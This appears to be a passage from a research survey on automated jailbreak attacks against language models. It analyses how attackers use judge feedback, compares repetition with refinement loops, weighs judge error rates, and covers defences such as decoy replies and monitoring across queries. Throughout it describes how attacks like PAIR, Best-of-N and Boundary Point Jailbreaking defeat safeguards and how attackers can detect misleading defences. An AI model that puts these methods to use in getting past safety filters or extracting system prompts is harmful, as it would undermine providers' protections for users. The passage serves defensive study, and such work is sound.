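Kaneko and Baldwin did not make clear which of these they meant. An early version of their paper describes signals and outcomes as drawn anew for each query, but its theorem keeps T fixed. The NeurIPS version drops that description but still defines T by applying a fixed test to the model's reply. An attacker who can run the same test on the reply already knows T, so token probabilities and reasoning add nothing about whether that reply succeeded. If they speed up an attack, they must do so in another way, such as by showing how close the prompt came to succeeding or which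 part of it to change.

Suppose that exactly one of a thousand prompts works and that the judge is perfect. If the prompts are unrelated, the attacker has to try them one at a time, which takes about 500 queries on average and 990 for a 99% chance of success. Zhu and colleagues study the similar problem of finding out whether any item in a list is a "yes", which takes one query per item even without noise. But the attacker would need only ten queries if each answer showed which half of the remaining prompts contained the working one.

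A refinement loop falls between these extremes. It works because similar prompts tend to get similar replies, so a verdict on one prompt is also evidence about others like it. The search often benefits most from information about what to try next, and a defence that hides only whether the last reply succeeded still reveals much of that information.

Rare success also makes a fairly accurate judge much less useful. In the example with a thousand prompts, a verdict that is right 90% of the time gives only about 0.0025 bits about whether its prompt worked, compared with 0.53 bits when success and failure are equally likely. The judge would wrongly report success on about a hundred of the 999 failures. An attack that stopped at the first reported success would end after about ten queries and would have found the working prompt less than 1% of the time.

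Rare success could also explain part of the slope in Kaneko and Baldwin's plots. If each prompt has a chance q of working, an attack needs 1/q queries on average, and a reply can reveal at most H(q) bits about its own outcome. When q falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of queries rises from 10 to 1,000 and the limit on the leak falls from 0.47 to 0.011 bits. The line through these points has a slope of about −1.2, even though this attacker learns nothing from one prompt to the next. The size of this effect in the plots depends on how common success was in the data used to estimate the leak.

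### Removing information and causing misreading

Mutual information measures how much an attacker could learn from a signal, whether or not the attacker interprets it correctly. A verdict that is wrong 90% of the time carries as much information as one that is right 90% of the time, because an attacker who knows it is usually wrong can reverse it.

| Verdict is right | Bits per verdict | Accuracy if the attacker believes it | Accuracy if the attacker knows its error rate |
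|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.53 | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 10% | 90% |

A defence can lower an attacker's accuracy in two ways. Random noise pushes the accuracy of the verdict towards 50% and removes information, so even an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works learns less from each query. Consistently misleading output pushes accuracy towards 10%, which does far more damage to an attacker who trusts it, but only as long as the attacker misreads it. AAA, a defence that reverses a classifier's scores, misleads attackers in this second way, and they got round it by searching in both directions.

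An attacker who suspects that the verdicts are either right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time can tell which, with 99% confidence, by checking the verdicts on five cases with known outcomes. The calculation is the same as for the majority vote. If the provider alters only replies to harmful requests, however, harmless test questions will not reveal the change, and someone may have to read the altered replies.

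An attacker can average out random noise by repeating a query, as with classifier scores. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2024) gives the example of a survey that asks people whether they have a criminal record and reverses each published answer with probability 1/6. If half of the people have a record, one published answer reveals about 0.35 bits about whether that person does. If the survey publishes several answers for the same person, each with independent noise, the total can't exceed 1 bit, but the remaining uncertainty shrinks exponentially with the number of answers.

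Repeating a prompt would not help the attacker if the provider reversed the outcome for a fixed half of all prompts, chosen secretly at random. Taylor and colleagues state the general principle that no number of observations can distinguish two possibilities that produce signals with the same probabilities. The attacker could still try a slightly different prompt, which would probably have the same true outcome but a separate random choice of whether to reverse it. The provider would also have to disguise each reversed response, whether refusal or success, as its opposite.

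### What rewording can hide

Some defences keep the meaning of a reply and change only its wording. The data-processing inequality limits what they can achieve. Let A be the original reply and A′ the reworded one, made from A without any other knowledge of T. Then

I(A′;T) ≤ I(A;T)

Rewording can lose information about T but cannot add any. Scarlett and Cevher give a short proof from the fact that someone who has A learns nothing more about T from A′. The same inequality means that an attacker cannot learn more about T from a verdict the judge computes from a reply than from the reply itself. This is one reason an updater that also reads the reply is harder to mislead.

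Suppose the outcome depends only on what the reply means, and the rewording preserves the whole meaning. A perfect reader can then recover the meaning from A′ and work out T from it, just as from A. The two sides of the inequality are equal, so the rewording hides nothing from this reader and can help only against one who makes mistakes.

Real judges make mistakes, and some researchers measure information with this in mind. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines the information in a signal as what a particular class of readers can extract from it. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original in the usual sense, but almost none of it is usable without the key. Decrypting the message makes the information usable again, so processing a signal can increase what readers with limited computation learn from it. The data-processing inequality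 rules this out for a perfect reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the two results are consistent because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

A rewording defence leaves the information in the reply but makes it harder for the judge to use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the usable information in a single reply can even be negative, meaning that the reader would have predicted better by ignoring the text. Similarly, an attacker who believes a verdict that is right 10% of the time would be more accurate tossing a coin.

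Kaneko and Baldwin's estimates also measure usable information, since they depend on what a network built on RoBERTa could extract from the replies. A stronger network might extract more.

How long a rewording defence lasts depends on the attacker's judge. The attacker can improve the judging by switching to a better model, combining several judges, or having another model restate each reply in plain words first. If the provider instead deletes the harmful details, no judge can recover them from that reply. But the provider then has to decide which details to delete, and ordinary users lose them too.

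## Tests of how much attacks depend on feedback

Misleading an attacker's judge helps only if the attack needs the judge's verdicts. An attack that sends dozens of prompts may succeed because each verdict improves the next prompt, or simply because a model that nearly always refuses will occasionally comply. If each attempt at a goal has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

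1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), a run of 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though later attempts are no better than earlier ones.

The obvious test is to run the same attack with and without feedback, under the same query limit. Researchers have rarely done this. Kaneko and Baldwin's slopes for adaptive and non-adaptive attacks do not show how much feedback raised the success rate. Most of the other evidence is also indirect.

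### Repetition without feedback

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested repetition on its own. They sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, and collected 100 answers to each, using the same wording every time. The answers varied because the model's word choice was partly random, as it is by default in Ollama, the program they used to run it. In their main benchmark, with one answer per request, none of the 50 requests succeeded. With 100 answers, the share of requests that succeeded at least once depended on who graded them.

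| Grading method | Requests with a success |
|---|---|
| Check for stock phrases of refusal | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring refusal, detail and credibility | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

The last two figures are more reliable, because some answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Even so, 42% is a high rate for a method that uses no feedback and no attack prompt.

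In the same study, PAIR succeeded on 8% of requests against Llama 2-7B, with up to nine answers per request. Qwen3-30B was both its in-loop judge and its grading judge. If 100 plain answers succeed on half of the requests, and all requests are equally hard, each answer has a 0.7% chance of success and nine answers would succeed on about 6% of requests. The expected figure is higher if some requests are easier than others. PAIR's 8% is only four requests out of 50, so the judge's verdicts gave it no clear advantage over asking nine times. This version of PAIR was much smaller than the original, with three parallel searches instead of 30.

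Repetition also helped DeepInception, an attack that uses a fixed template and no feedback. Against Vicuna-7B, another small model, it succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer each and 66% with five. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with an attack that rewords a request over several rounds and checks each reply for refusal. That attack succeeded on 64% of requests with five searches of up to five rounds each, but on 16% with one search. When both attacks were limited to five answers per request, the one without feedback did far better. But the attacks also use different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the value of feedback.

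In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about attacks rest on "apples-to-oranges" comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers also collect as many answers to the unmodified requests as the attack receives, to see how much of the attack's success comes from extra attempts.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that the measured success rate rises with the number of answers, but that most of the rise comes early. In a larger test in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), an attack made small random changes to each prompt until one worked. Against Llama 2-7B, it succeeded on 91.4% of goals within 1,200 attempts and 98.0% within 3,600.

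The same attack made much less progress against defended versions of the model. Against one of them, it succeeded on 17.3% of goals within 1,200 attempts and only 22.0% within 7,200. If all goals had been equally hard, the formula would have given 68% after 7,200 attempts. The actual figure was lower because goals differ in difficulty. Repeated attempts soon succeed on goals with a reasonable chance per attempt and almost never succeed on the rest, so feedback has the most room to help on the harder goals.

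Output perturbation has few ways to disrupt an attacker that only repeats prompts. Such an attacker uses the judge's verdicts only to decide when to stop, so a false success can end the search, but a misleading score cannot misdirect it.

### Success after repeated refusals

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusals help attackers, and gives this as a reason for ProAct, a defence that returns decoy replies. The paper examines 100 PAIR attacks on a model behind an input filter, which blocks harmful requests and returns a refusal. It reports the cumulative success rate at each step, and the other two columns in the table are calculated from it.

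| Step | Successful so far | First succeeded at this step | Share of remaining attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12 | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 14 | 16% |
| 3 | 36% | 10 | 14% |
| 4 | 80% | 44 | 69% |
| 5 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the filter's accurate refusals guided the attacker towards prompts that got past it. But they counted only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the cumulative rate had to reach 100% and does not show that PAIR usually gets past the filter within five steps. In another of their tests, with an input filter in front of GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, PAIR succeeded on 0.9% of 3,817 goals.

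The timing of the successes is more informative. Twelve attacks succeeded at step 1 and 44 at step 4. If each attack's chance of success had stayed the same from step to step, step 1 would have produced the most new successes on average, even with a mix of easy and hard goals. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large rise, so the later prompts were probably better at passing the filter.

Zhao and colleagues did not run these attacks without feedback, so that improvement may not have come from the refusals. An attacker model asked for several different prompts might try more unusual ones as it went along, whether or not it saw the replies. A useful comparison would let the attacker model write five different prompts without telling it what happened to any of them. Sending the same prompt five times would not be a fair comparison, because the team used settings that make a model give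 almost the same answer each time.

### Changing one part of an attack

*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It describes an attacker that learns to choose among 17 ways of revising a prompt. The target was Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba.

| How the attacker chose revisions | Success rate | Average turns per success |
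|---|---|---|
| At random | 64% | 4.53 |
| The same kind every time | 74% | 2.80 |
| Trained on a judge's scores | 88% | 2.45 |

Choosing the kind of revision at random succeeded on almost two-thirds of goals. Training the attacker on the judge's scores raised the success rate by 24 percentage points and nearly halved the number of turns. Part of that gain may have come from learning which kind of revision works best in general, since always using the same one added ten points over random choice. The judge's scores shaped the attacker during training, so this test shows the value of learning from earlier attacks more than the value of a verdict on the last reply.

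Benchmarks that split attacks into parts can show where the gains come from. Zhang and colleagues first examined the number of attempts. They allowed five multi-turn attacks up to 50 exchanges each, then limited them to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. The table gives success rates as scored by each attack's own judge.

| Attack | GPT-4o, up to 50 | GPT-4o, up to 10 | GPT-5, up to 50 | GPT-5, up to 10 |
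|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |

ActorBreaker lost more than half of its successes on both models, and X-Teaming lost more than 40% of its successes on GPT-5. Both attacks can abandon a failing conversation and start another with a new plan, so part of their success came from having several chances. Crescendo hardly depended on the larger budget. Its success rate against GPT-4o rose by five points, which gives some idea of how much these figures vary by chance.

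Zhang and colleagues started from Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with the corresponding part of another attack. Changing how the attack wrote new prompts made the largest difference. Changing how it repaired failed prompts, or how it decided when to retry or stop, had a smaller effect.

Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under controlled conditions, read the target model's earlier replies when they write a new prompt, so feedback enters through the part that mattered most. Judge verdicts might still matter little, because the steps that use them most directly, repairing prompts and deciding when to retry, mattered less. The replacement parts also used feedback, so the experiment compares different ways of using it and does not measure what happens when an attack has none.

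A test of planning has the same limit. X-Teaming prepares a set of different plans before it starts, whereas Crescendo follows one fixed plan. Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's prompt-writing method repeatedly, with enough randomness that each conversation went differently. After several runs, it did about as well as X-Teaming's separate plans, and it reached that level sooner. Repetition could thus replace planning, but both versions kept X-Teaming's score-based method of repairing prompts and choosing the next step.

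More detailed feedback may help attacks succeed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's refusal-based retries with X-Teaming's score-based parts, Crescendo's success rate rose by more than 20 percentage points on several target models. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that an attack whose judge returned grades on several criteria succeeded more often within ten queries than its rivals, though it also differed from them in other ways.

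Gong and colleagues tested a defence that corrupts feedback by rewording the replies X-Teaming receives. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 73.0% to 30.8% even when they made it continue after a top score, so it relies on feedback for more than determining when to stop.

### Three kinds of feedback in prompt leaking

Attackers who try to extract a hidden system prompt find it harder to judge their success, because they do not know the prompt's text. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers with different feedback in this setting.

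Many applications reveal their system prompts without the attacker having to search for a query that works. Yang and colleagues tried queries from public sources on 1,200 commercial applications, sending each query ten times, and more than 80% of the applications revealed their prompts. Feedback becomes more important when a defence stops these queries. Yang and colleagues built one such defence, AREA, which adds trained input to the system prompt so that the model pays more attention to an instruction not to reveal the prompt.

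The tests of AREA used Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, with ten hidden system prompts. In each round, GPT-4.1 wrote five new queries based on the best earlier ones. After 100 rounds, an attacker had sent 500 queries. The three versions of the attack differed in how they scored the results.

| Attacker | Source of the score | Result against AREA |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate-guided | Similarity to ten other system prompts that the attacker knows | Much less leakage than without a defence |
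| Response-only | A judge's estimate, based on the visible reply | Less leakage than without a defence, with a slight rise over time |
| Oracle selection | Similarity to the true hidden prompt | Similarity of about 0.67 after 90 rounds |

The surrogate-guided attacker developed its queries using accurate scores on known prompts. These queries extracted the known prompts almost completely but worked much less well on the hidden prompts, which were the actual target. An attacker can therefore have precise feedback and still learn little about its target.

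The response-only attacker is closest to an ordinary refinement loop. Its judge rated each reply from 0 to 10 by how much of a system prompt the reply seemed to contain. A higher rating did not always mean that more of the true prompt had leaked, so the attacker sometimes kept a worse query over a better one.

Oracle selection used the same queries and replies as the response-only attack. The only difference was that Yang and colleagues picked the best reply afterwards by comparing the replies with the hidden prompt. The gap between the two results therefore comes entirely from knowing which reply to pick. The response-only attack had already produced replies that contained more of the hidden prompt, but it did not select them.

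The similarity of 0.67 measures how close two texts are in meaning, not how much of the prompt leaked word for word. Ordinary attacks on the same defended model averaged 0.13. When the team read the replies, they found mostly paraphrases and general restatements. Picking the best of 450 replies also gives a higher figure than averaging them, and the best score can only improve as the number of replies grows. Part of the result therefore comes from repetition again, here with a perfect judge to pick the best reply.

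Yang and colleagues call oracle selection an upper bound, but it is an upper bound only for the replies this search produced. An attacker with accurate scores during the search could also have used them to write better queries. The experiment did not include an attacker without feedback, so it shows how much the accuracy of a verdict matters but not how much less successful the attack would be without any verdict.

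The result suggests that a wrong verdict can protect information that has already reached the attacker. This works best when the reply is hard to check. A jailbreak attacker who reads the replies may recognise a success that the judge missed, but someone reading a partial paraphrase of an unknown system prompt has much less evidence to judge it by.

### The attacker's judge as an output filter

A provider can also use a good judge to block harmful replies. Tan and colleagues tested this with Jev, the judge model from their own attack. Jev estimates how likely a reply is to engage with the harmful request and how specific its content is. The filter blocks the reply if the product of the two estimates is at least 0.5.

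They applied the filter to the results of four attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, with 100 AdvBench requests and ten queries per request. They used HarmBench's classifier to determine which attacks succeeded.

| Attack | No filter | Llama Guard on replies | Jev on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 57% | 24% | 3% |
| TAP | 76% | 23% | 4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 45% | 10% | 1% |
| Tan and colleagues' attack | 86% | 28% | 1% |

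Jev blocked far more than Llama Guard did, but no attacker adapted to either filter. Tan and colleagues applied them only to the final prompt or reply that each attack had selected, so blocks could not influence the search. When Mehrotra and colleagues placed an earlier version of Llama Guard inside the attack loop, it lowered TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo only slightly. The models and filters differ, but the contrast shows why it matters whether a filter is applied during the search or only afterwards.

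The 1% for Tan and colleagues' own attack is also less impressive than it looks, because that attack uses Jev to choose its final reply and prefers replies with high scores, which are the ones a Jev filter blocks. The results for the other three attacks are more convincing because those attacks used different judges. The test used only harmful requests, so it does not show how often the filter would block an ordinary answer.

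### Monitoring across queries

Once a filter is in use, an attacker can see which requests it blocks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that this signal alone can be enough to defeat strong filters, though the attack takes hundreds of thousands of queries and triggers many flags. Random search without this signal failed even against basic filters. This is the clearest sign that repeated attempts alone cannot defeat some targets.

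The attack needs so many queries that providers have a way to respond. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the conference paper on the same work, recommends that providers supplement checks on single exchanges with monitoring for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. UK AISI's tests took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filter and 800,000 against OpenAI's, on accounts that were exempt from bans. UK AISI notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. Both companies have since developed specific countermeasures.

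Monitoring of this kind works best against attacks that gain little information from each query. An attacker who needs half a million blocked requests, or who sends the same request a hundred times, leaves much more evidence than a refinement loop that succeeds within ten queries. If a provider reduces what each reply reveals, attackers may therefore need more queries, which would slow the attack and make it easier to notice.

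## Why wording changes a judge's verdict

A provider can mislead an attacker's judge by rewording its model's replies only if the judge reacts to wording as well as content, and tests show that judges do. But restyling replies has mostly made judges miss harmful content, while a provider gains more when the judge mistakes a useless reply for a successful jailbreak.

### The judge's task

A judge's instructions define what counts as success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges that use quite different definitions. The table shows the main formats, including simpler ones that attacks often use.

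| Format | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase check | Refused or not refused | A search for stock phrases, with no model |
| Yes-or-no question | One verdict on the whole reply | JailbreakBench |
| Numerical scale | A single score | X-Teaming (1 to 5), TAP (1 to 10) |
| Rubric | Several ratings, combined by a formula | StrongREJECT |
| Sub-questions | A weighted score for each part of the request | JADES |
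| Fine-tuned classifier | Yes or no, from a model trained for this task | HarmBench |

StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, shows how wording can enter a score. Its judge decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the formula is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

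A refusal scores 0. A vague but confident reply, rated 2 for specificity and 5 for convincingness, scores 0.625. With a threshold of 0.5, that reply counts as a success even though it contains little useful information.

A single score also hides the difference between a reply's attitude and its practical help. A reply can condemn a harmful act and still explain how to do it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) therefore uses two ratings, each from 0 to 2. The first is for whether the reply treats the act as acceptable, and the second for whether it helps someone carry it out. Rewording a reply can easily change the first rating, but should not change the second if the judge follows its instructions.

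### Sounding helpful and being helpful

A judge records a false success when it rewards a reply that sounds compliant but contains nothing useful. It records a false failure when it misses a useful reply, for instance because the reply opens with a warning or uses cautious language.

Souly and colleagues found that many of the successes reported in early jailbreak research were false. For example, another team had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into a little-used language. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the replies were empty or incoherent.

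They then paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to 60 forbidden requests and took the median rating for each reply. The replies came from four models, one of which had no safety training, so that the set would include enough real successes. The table shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Average difference from human ratings |
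|---|---|
| Phrase check | +0.48 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 |
| PAIR's scoring prompt | +0.15 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.16 |

The same team wrote the rubric and the instructions for the human raters, which may favour the rubric. But the HarmBench classifier, which came from another group, did nearly as well.

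The moderation classifier had the opposite problem. On replies that people rated at least partly harmful, its average error was 0.76 out of 1. It flags harmful language and does not check whether a reply fulfils the request. Kaneko and Baldwin's jailbreak tests relied on this classifier and may therefore have missed many useful replies.

Empty replies are so common partly because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues applied 37 attacks to the model without safety training, which would answer anyway. The attacks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to make this model's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. An attack can therefore stop a model from refusing but leave it less able to answer, and a judge that checks only whether the model refused will count the result as a success.

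### The same content in another style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested wording more directly. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies and had a language model rewrite each one as a list, a news report and a story. People labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The story style had the largest effect on the judges.

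| Judge | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, story | False successes, original | False successes, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench judge missed 12 more of the 50 harmful replies when they read like stories. Formatting replies as lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. The sample is so small that a single reply changes a result by two percentage points, but the larger shifts are hard to attribute to chance.

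Three of the four judges became more likely to call any reply safe. This helps a provider less than a shift towards "unsafe" would, because an attack keeps searching after a reply is judged safe. Only Llama Guard 3 wrongly counted more replies as successful jailbreaks, and the increase was just three replies.

Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text around the replies. WildGuard, the most accurate judge in the original test, then missed every harmful reply. None of these additions raised any judge's rate of false successes.

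Evidence that wording can raise scores comes from a different task, judging the quality of answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, altered poor answers, including translations, summaries and computer code, to make judges rate them more highly. A provider that alters a reply is in a similar position, since it controls the text but not the judge.

The effect of an alteration depended heavily on the judge's instructions. One alteration made Mistral-7B, a small open model, prefer a poor translation to the reference translation 37.5% of the time under one set of instructions and 96% under another. Instructions optimised for robustness cut the rate to 14%. A provider that cannot see the attacker's instructions to the judge therefore cannot know how strongly a rewording will affect the verdict.

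Judges were harder to fool on mathematics, logic and factual recall than on summaries, where quality is partly a matter of opinion. Judging harmfulness is probably somewhere in between. Many of the alterations inserted text aimed at the judge, which a provider could hardly add to replies that ordinary users read.

### Judging replies produced by attacks

Developers often test judges on ordinary harmful and harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how judges perform on replies produced by attacks, which can be garbled or evasive. The study ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that a StrongREJECT classifier had flagged as successful attacks.

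Four other judges then rated a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, they did only slightly better than guessing. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right as little as 45% of the time.

The low figure comes from a sample that contained only replies one judge had already marked as successful, which removed most of the easy refusals. It therefore does not show that judges in general are no better than chance. In Mu's tests, the same HarmBench classifier matched human labels on 88.3% of 400 replies, including refusals. The low figure is more relevant to an attack that stops at the first reported success, because such an attack also ends with a reply that a judge has marked as successful.

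The first judge also performed poorly. If the paper's counts are right, 5,205 of the replies this judge flagged were harmless and 1,437 were harmful, so 78% were false successes. The paper swaps the percentages for the two groups, but the counts fit its statement that the most harmless rating was the most common.

Attacks that make many attempts benefited most from such errors. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that the judge rates as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful.

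### When real successes are rare

False successes can outnumber real ones when real ones are rare, as in the earlier example with one working prompt in a thousand. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of recent commercial models, provides realistic error rates. Its judge uses GPT-5.4 mini to score a reply for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contains. A reply must pass all three thresholds to count as a success.

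In a check against 600 human labels, this judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The researchers had re-examined the human label wherever it disagreed with the judge, which could only raise agreement, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher. The table applies the published rates to 10,000 replies.

| Real successes | Found by the judge | False successes | Share of reported successes that are real | Reported success rate |
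|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,820 | 115 | 97% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 764 | 207 | 79% | 9.7% |
| 300 | 229 | 223 | 51% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 76 | 228 | 25% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 8 | 230 | 3% | 2.4% |

When fewer than about 2.9% of replies are real successes, the judge reports more false successes than real ones. When 10% are real, the successes it misses nearly cancel the false ones it reports, so the reported rate of 9.7% looks accurate even though a fifth of the reported successes are false. When 1% are real, the reported rate is three times the true rate. An attack that stopped at the first reported success would then send about 33 prompts on average and end with a real jailbreak only one time in four.

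In a milder case from Mu's data, people judged 73 of 330 replies to be successes, and the JailbreakBench judge agreed with them on 85.5% of all replies. But only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real, which works out to 55 real and 30 false.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of Best-of-N, reports a more extreme case. On the 20 hardest prompts, almost all the successes one judge reported were false. The judge wrongly accepted about 1.4% of the replies to these prompts. If those errors were independent, 100 attempts at a prompt would have a 76% chance of producing at least one false success.

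### Rubrics, newer models and panels

Better instructions do make judges more accurate. Mu gave five of the six judges the same underlying model, so differences among those five came from their methods. JADES, which breaks the request into sub-questions, was the most accurate, with 92.3% agreement on a set of replies built by its own developers and 95.2% on a set built by others. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on the first set and 3.9% on the second. StrongREJECT's rubric came second, and judges that asked for a single overall verdict did worse.

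*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that general-purpose judges became more consistent when they wrote a rubric for a question and applied it to every answer. However, a judge may not follow a rubric that conflicts with its own standards. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their own. Maple and colleagues used detailed rules and several judges, but the judges still tended to label safe replies unsafe.

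Newer models are not clearly more robust. In Li and colleagues' tests, altered answers raised GPT-5's scores in 83% of cases, compared with 71% for the older GPT-4o. The average rise for GPT-5 was only about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for changes in answer quality. That would rarely turn a clear failure into a top score, but it could change which of two similar prompts an attack keeps.

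Panels of judges help less than their size suggests, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

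*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a pattern among safety judges similar to the one Kohli found in a test unrelated to safety. When the other three judges were all wrong about a reply, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a newer type of judge also shared its mistakes with language models. In 82 of 83 cases where it was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

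When judges make the same mistakes, a rewording that fools one is more likely to fool others. This helps a provider that doesn't know which judge an attacker uses.

### What the errors mean for defenders and for published results

Judge errors are most useful to a provider when real successes are rare. Suppose that 1% of replies are real successes and the judge has the error rates from the leaderboard. If rewording raised the judge's false-positive rate from 2.3% to 10%, the share of reported successes that are real would fall from one in four to one in 14. If rewording instead made the judge miss half of the real successes, the share would fall to about one in six.

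A provider therefore needs wording that makes harmless replies look like successful jailbreaks, which the style changes in *Know Thy Judge* seldom achieved. Gong and colleagues train a model to produce such wording. An attacker can respond by collecting several reported successes before stopping, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends for researchers. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of being real, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of three was real. The attacker would need more queries and still have to work out which reported successes were real.

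For researchers, the same errors make published success rates hard to compare. If they know that a judge wrongly accepts a share a of failures and misses a share b of successes, they can estimate the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

Correcting a reported success rate of 3.0% with the leaderboard's error rates gives 1%. But the correction works only if those error rates hold for the replies being judged, and error rates vary by topic. On chemical threats, the leaderboard's judge marked 7.6% of failures as successes, over three times its overall rate. If 1% of replies about chemical threats were real successes, the judge would report about 8%, and correcting that with the overall error rates would still give about 8%.

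*A Coin Flip for Safety* notes that defences may make judges even less accurate, but it did not test defences that paraphrase replies. A researcher who grades reworded replies with an automatic judge would need human labels for those replies to know the judge's error rates.

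## ProAct: decoy replies that end the search early

ProAct is a defence designed to end the attacker's search early by making the attacker's judge report a false success. Zhao and colleagues at Columbia University released it in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026. When the target model refuses a request, ProAct replaces the refusal with a decoy reply, which is harmless text that looks like a successful jailbreak. Decoys stopped most attacks in the team's tests. But ProAct can use them only after a refusal, and anyone whose request the model refuses by mistake receives a false answer.

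### How ProAct makes a decoy

Zhao and colleagues state the aim as a formula. For a reply r, let J(r) be 1 if the attacker's judge calls it harmful and 0 if not, and let H(r) be 1 if it really is harmful and 0 if not. The defence tries to maximise the average of

J(r) × (1 − H(r))

The product is 1 only when the judge labels a harmless reply harmful. It is 0 for an open refusal, because the judge labels it harmless, and for a real jailbreak, because the reply is harmful.

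The revised version works in three steps.

1. A refusal judge reads the request and the target model's reply. If the target complied, the user receives the reply unchanged, even if it is harmful. If the target refused, the refusal judge sums up the topic in at most five words.
2. A second model, the defender, writes a decoy from this summary. It does not work from the original request, which makes it less likely to give real help by accident.
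3. A surrogate evaluator stands in for the attacker's judge, which the provider cannot see. It labels the decoy safe or unsafe and gives its reasons. If the label is "safe", the defender uses the reasons to write a more convincing decoy.

The last two steps repeat until the evaluator returns "unsafe" or the defender runs out of attempts. If the attempts run out, ProAct sends the latest decoy anyway. The defender therefore runs a refinement loop much like the attacker's.

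Many decoys are strings of emoji or encoded characters labelled as containing the requested instructions. In a test on HarmBench topics, 91% of decoys eventually passed the surrogate evaluator when the defender could choose any style, and those that passed took about two attempts. When the defender could use only one kind of encoding, 71% to 85% passed.

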